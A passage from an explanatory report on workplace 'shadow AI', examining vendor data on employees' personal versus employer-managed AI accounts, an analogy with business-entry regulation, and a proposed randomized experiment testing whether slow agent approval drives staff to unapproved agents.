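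Missing records would also distort the break-even calculation. If firms attribute some incidents involving unapproved agents to human error, those agents will look safer than they are. The banks' penalties can't substitute for the missing records, because they reflect what regulators chose to punish rather than measured losses.

### Entry rules and unofficial economies

Economists have studied a similar question about whole countries. In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues counted the steps needed to start a business legally in 85 countries. The number ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic, and the official time from 2 to 152 business days. Countries with heavier entry rules had larger unofficial economies and more corruption, but not better public or private goods.

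This fits the idea that a slow official route drives people to an unofficial one. It also raises the possibility that the official route does little to protect anyone. But the study compares countries at one point in time, and a weak or corrupt government could cause both heavy rules and widespread informal business. Officials might also add rules because so many businesses already avoid the existing ones, just as a firm might add approvals after discovering shadow agents.

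The incentives also differ. An unregistered business can avoid taxes, inspections and labor laws for years, so the entry procedure may be a minor factor in its decision not to register. An employee with a shadow agent avoids much less, and their employer can inspect their laptop and fire them. The study's method may be more useful here than its result, because researchers could count the steps and days that different firms require to approve the same agent, then see whether shadow agents are more common where the process is longer.

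### Personal accounts after approved tools arrive

Other evidence comes from firms that make the official route easier by introducing approved tools. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling employees' use of online services, reports figures from its customers' networks. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%. The share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%.

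As with Netskope's healthcare figures, the number of people using personal accounts can rise even as their share of AI users falls. The number of AI users at the average organization tripled over the same period. An organization that began with 78 of its 100 AI users on personal accounts would have had 141 out of 300 a year later, a rise of about 80%.

The European figures support the same conclusion. Netskope's *Threat Labs Report Europe 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people using AI rose from 35% to 65% over the year. Among those users, the share with personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*. Multiplying the two shares gives about 28% of all staff on personal accounts at both the start and end of the year. These calculations are rough because they combine averages from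 different organizations.

Approved tools may still have limited the use of personal accounts. If 79% of European AI users had kept using personal accounts as AI spread, about 51% of all staff would have been using one by the end of the year. The tools may have attracted people new to AI without reducing the number who used personal accounts. The data can't show whether those newcomers would otherwise have opened personal accounts or not used AI at all.

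In its next report, which *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026) dates to July 27, Netskope (2026) found that the shift to managed accounts had stopped around March and slightly reversed. By then 56% of AI users had only managed accounts, 30% had only personal ones and 14% used both. The people using both already had an approved tool, so the lack of one can't explain why they kept a personal account. They may have wanted a different product, or one that their employer was still reviewing.

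Netskope's records also don't show when each firm introduced an approved tool, and many firms were restricting other tools at the same time. In the 2025 data, 90% of organizations blocked at least one AI application. Employees who switched to their own phones in response would mostly disappear from the records, which could have happened at the Australian infrastructure operator that blocked public tools early. An employer may also permit personal accounts. Netskope benefits if customers believe that shadow AI persists and that controls reduce it, and its report supports both beliefs.

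Another security vendor, Akamai, reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations ran through personal identities. A further 14% used a work email address connected to a personal license, which a company could easily mistake for approved use. These are shares of conversations, not people, so they can't be compared directly with Netskope's figures.

In the network data, two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, were in use at 75% and 58% of organizations by July 2026, up from under 1% for each a year earlier. The data don't show whether employers approved this use, because an organization would count whether it had bought licenses for every engineer or one engineer had connected a private account.

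### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied how hard it is to get an agent approved within firms and then measured the use of shadow agents, so the third link has no direct causal test.

A firm could run an experiment on approval delays without slowing anyone down. Suppose clearing a new agent takes six weeks, and the firm is hiring enough reviewers to cut this to three days. It can't speed up the process for every team at once, so it draws lots to decide which teams go first. The security checks stay the same, so only the wait differs between teams. Choosing whole teams is better than choosing individuals, because colleagues copy each other's tools. After six months, researchers compare the teams, and the firm then gives everyone the faster process.

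The firm could use a separate random draw to choose which teams see fewer permission prompts. This would show whether people turn to shadow agents because of the wait for clearance, the prompts in approved tools, or both. Researchers should also record how many people switch off checks or stop using agents, since either could be more common than using a shadow agent.

Measuring shadow agents would be the hardest part. Software on company laptops could look for them, but someone would have to check for false alarms by hand. Outside researchers could also run an anonymous survey and promise not to give the employer individual answers. If 20% of people in the slow teams and 10% in the fast teams admitted to using a shadow agent, a standard calculation suggests that about 200 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, or closer to 400 if teammates tended to behave alike.

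People may lie even in an anonymous survey. To reduce this, researchers can show half the respondents a list of harmless habits and the other half the same list plus "used an agent without approval", then ask only how many apply. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives an estimate of how common shadow agents are, and nobody has to admit to using one. But this method is much less precise than asking directly. Detecting the same difference could take about 12,500 people, so several large firms would probably have to take part.

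The same study could test the fourth link by comparing harm per task, but people would need amnesty to report their shadow agents' tasks and incidents honestly.

If shadow agents became less common in the fast teams than in the slow ones, that would be strong evidence for the third link. If the fast teams used approved agents more but shadow agents just as much, the wait would be preventing useful work without driving people to break the rules. Employees might also keep using a shadow agent out of habit after the wait ended, so researchers should look separately at new hires, who never experienced the old process.

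Firms that add approvals for only some teams could learn about their effects more easily by comparing those teams with the rest. Amazon's reported reset covered only some systems, so a comparison could have shown how much the second review slowed engineers down. But it would have been a poor test of the third link, because engineers who used a shadow agent would still have needed the second review.
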